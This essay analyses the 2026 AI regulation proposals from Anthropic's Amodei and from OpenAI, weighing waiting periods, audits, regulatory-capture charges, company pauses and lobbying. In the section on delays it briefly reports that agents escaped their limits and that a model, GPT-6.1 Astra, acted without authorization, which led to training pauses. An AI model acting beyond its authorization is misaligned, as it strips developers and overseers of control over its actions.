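- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
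- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. The government could stop a release or a training run.
- Embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside, as bank examiners do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

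Parekh points out that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train AI. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on models' abilities, because they reward companies for making models safer.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, though an agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. According to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei called it a "control rod" for the automation of AI research. If companies use each model to develop its successor as soon as that model is ready, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to study it. A compulsory wait would restore some of that time.

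Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry would raise in steps as companies proved their safeguards. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged a weakness in this measure, because laboratories calculate it differently.

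OpenAI's essay gives no role to government and sets no penalties. It is much less specific about enforcement than Amodei's proposal, and it does not expand on the company's September call for mandatory rules.

### Who would bear the cost?

The table compares Amodei's five proposals with what his company and OpenAI already do.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
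| Risk assessments | Every covered developer, at a similar cost per model for large and small companies | Anthropic has begun assessing models during training and internal use; OpenAI also publishes risk reports |
| Tests and audits | Developers, and taxpayers if an agency runs the tests | Both companies let outsiders test models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers, in staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | METR has had access to Anthropic since October; OpenAI has made the same commitment |
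| Waiting period | Companies that rely most on AI in their research | Anthropic waits 14 days; OpenAI has announced no wait |
| Power to block models | Companies with the most capable models, and their customers | Both have held models back by choice, but no outsider can make them do so under these plans |

Requiring risk assessments and tests would change the two leading companies' behaviour least. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that the major companies already test their models and doubts that compulsory audits would have much effect. He also worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy.

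Anthropic does not meet the more demanding rules its chief executive has proposed. It waits 14 days, while he wants the law to require about 60 to 90. Thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they have trade secrets to protect.

Waiting would hurt the leaders most, since they have the strongest models to use in research. But a waiting period could also protect a lead. Suppose two companies each need six months to build a model, and one is two months ahead. If both then have to wait 75 days, they both finish later and the gap is still two months. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, the second company can skip the wait and catch up. A company's position on which models the rule should cover would therefore help show whether it is trying to protect its lead.

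### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

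The arithmetic gives his argument some support. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost a developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. Investors would know this before funding the start-up, so some competitors might never be founded.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, would face further problems because their developers can't recall them after release or make users wait before doing research with them. A regulator worried about misuse would therefore find it easier to approve a closed model, which its owner can monitor and switch off. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, and open ones are often their cheapest competition. In 2025, Yann LeCun accused companies of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models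 out of existence.

Regulatory capture can also happen without anyone lying. The leading companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, and legislators have already copied the companies' safety frameworks into SB 53. An agency writing technical standards would probably turn to the same experts, who would describe the methods they know. A newcomer with a different kind of system would then have to meet standards that fit the leading companies' systems.

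According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, also objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. That is an exaggeration, because Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But even a sound written procedure might not protect a company that officials dislike, and Anthropic had reason to know this after June.

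The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* extended the charge to countries, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei is open about wanting to preserve the US lead. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

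### Would the rules really fall on small companies?

The proposals need not apply to small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework that limits the duties to developers of models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. The state laws also reserve their most extensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company of that size, the $10 million in the example would be 2% of revenue, while a business that builds a small custom model would pay nothing.

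However, the same framework would eventually base its thresholds on models' abilities instead of computing power, since dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. More developers would then have to comply, including some small ones.

VandeHei and Allen also report a different answer to Sacks. Safety advocates have long warned that people can download small models, customize them and remove most of the safeguards. This may be true, but it weakens the defence that small companies would be exempt. Whatever either side's motives, legislators have to choose between exempting small models, which leaves a large gap in the rules if they are dangerous, and covering them, in which case Sacks is right about the cost.

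The economist Alex Tabarrok has another reason to doubt that the companies are attempting regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are often wary of the industry. He has a point about the essays, but a public debate about principles can still end in private negotiations over the wording of the rules.

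Better evidence against capture is that Amodei rejects two things a company trying to shape the rules for profit would probably want: a federal law that replaces stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and he wants companies that comply with AI legislation to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

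Anthropic's lobbying may not always have matched this. In October, a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay may reflect that revision. If so, the company may have changed its position under public pressure, or it may have corrected a poorly drafted bill.

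Some critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A company facing a possible ban would have a commercial reason to propose something milder, though it would also do so if it believed a ban would fail.

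### What the delays show

A sacrifice is evidence of a company's beliefs only if a company without those beliefs would not have made it. Suppose a delay costs 10 and brings good publicity worth 4. A company that cares only about profit won't delay, but one that also values the extra safety at 8 will, because 4 + 8 is more than 10. If the publicity were worth 12, both companies would delay, and outsiders could not tell which one valued safety.

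OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Business Standard reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of most of its strongest models, which it said hurt its competitive position. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

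The two training pauses followed incidents in which agents had escaped their limits. A company interested only in profit might also have stopped its agents, since another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of a motive other than profit, because OpenAI gave up sales of a new model. But a model that acts without authorization is also a poor product, and selling it during an FTC investigation would have been risky.

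Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay. The Business Times quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier.

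The true loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to UA.News. Better security protects its models from theft, which benefits the company whatever its managers believe about AI's risk to humanity.

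Anthropic made another sacrifice that received less attention. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Freedom Bunker says that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's customers can therefore buy a newer model from a competitor during the pause.

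Anthropic announced all this soon after its stock market listing on 19 November, which raised about $81 billion. Its shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and rose about 8% early on the day it appeared. The rise suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, although share prices move for many reasons. Alberto notes that some people had already read the September essay as marketing before the listing. The dates alone don't show whether they were right, since a company worried about the summer's incidents would have had reason to speak at the same time.

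### Weaker promises and political money

Anthropic's record also contains evidence against its sincerity. In February 2026 it removed a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This position has some logic, because a developer that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But it also lets Anthropic use competition as an excuse not to pause, and the original pledge was supposed to hold under competitive pressure.

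The November delay makes this look a little better. If leading companies are only months apart, Anthropic waited when the new policy probably did not require it to.

Both companies also kept releasing models while they warned about them. Anthropic released Fable 5 the day before Amodei's June essay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra despite its warning about monitoring, then released two more models in November. The companies would answer that these models had safeguards and that their warnings concern stronger ones, but outsiders cannot verify much of that.

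A political donation is clearer evidence of which rules a donor wants than of why the donor wants them. In February 2026, the month it weakened its pledge, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company might make that donation because it fears catastrophe or because it expects regulation to hurt its rivals.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It has opposed state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman donated as an individual, and the group says it wants national rules instead of rules that vary by state. OpenAI also prefers national rules, as it did when it opposed SB 1047, but defeating state laws leaves companies with fewer duties until Congress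 acts. Brockman's support for that effort is in tension with the essay on human control he signed in November.

Companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they discuss, but not whether they supported a bill or what changes they asked for. The public therefore learned more about Anthropic's aims from the leaked draft than it could from the company's lobbying reports.

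### What governments have adopted

Governments have mostly adopted the proposals that burden the leading companies least. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. Anthropic and OpenAI already did some of this. It requires no waiting period, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord.

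Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think it is enough. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he argues that a single company breaking a voluntary commitment could endanger the public. He therefore wants Congress to make the main duties compulsory.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills about outside checks on AI. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private organizations that would certify AI systems as safe. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules. Better auditors would make the companies' promises easier to verify, which is a reason to view their support favourably.

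SB 813 could also have helped AI companies in court, because an early version gave developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Amodei rejects this kind of protection in his November essay. A company that mainly wanted the protection would have lost interest when legislators weakened the defence, but one that wanted only the outside checks would have supported the bill without it.

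Congress passed none of Amodei's five proposals in the days after his essay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. The administration's meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December did not make the accord binding.

The measures closest to becoming law in early December were three export-control bills that Anthropic and OpenAI both support. The Business Times reports that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. The three bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. There is a serious security case for them, but Anthropic and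 OpenAI also stand to gain. Most of the direct cost would fall on Nvidia and equipment makers, while the two companies' Chinese competitors would find it harder to train large models.

The administration already had something like the power to block models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it in October as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Companies seem to have come under government control without the protections that Amodei wanted alongside it.

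Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up, and any federal law would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress and that some senators want a special committee. The bill's text would show how much of the companies' proposals legislators had adopted.

### Why concern and self-interest can look the same

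A company can sincerely want the AI race to slow down and still keep racing. The table gives made-up payoffs for two companies that count both profit and the value each places on safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Company A does better by racing whether B slows down (7 rather than 6) or races (4 rather than 1), and the same is true of B. They therefore race and get 4 each, although both would sincerely prefer a law that slowed them both down, which would give them 6 each. The same incentives would also explain why Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days but asks for a law requiring at least 60.

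But the table could equally describe a cartel. If the companies slowed down together, they could spend less on chips and wait longer before replacing expensive models. They might get 6 instead of 4 because their profits rose, even if the risk to the public stayed the same. Competition law restricts such agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. A safety exemption from competition law would therefore need a limit, such as letting companies agree on tests and waiting periods but not on prices.

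Even a single executive may both fear an accident and own shares that gain from stricter rules, so the question of which motive is the real one may have no answer. Legislators can still ask whether a company would support a rule without the part that benefits the company.

Lawmakers could turn Amodei's proposals into a bill that exempts small developers, lets the second-placed company skip the waiting period, and leaves states free to pass stricter laws. If Anthropic still lobbied for that bill, protecting its market position would be a poor explanation. A simpler test for OpenAI is whether it says which authority should enforce its proposed limits and what should happen to a company that exceeds them.

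Anthropic's delay may provide some evidence sooner. The company says it will postpone training beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work. A second postponement would probably cost more than the first and win less praise. METR's evaluators, who have access to the company, could report whether the safeguards were ready when training began.
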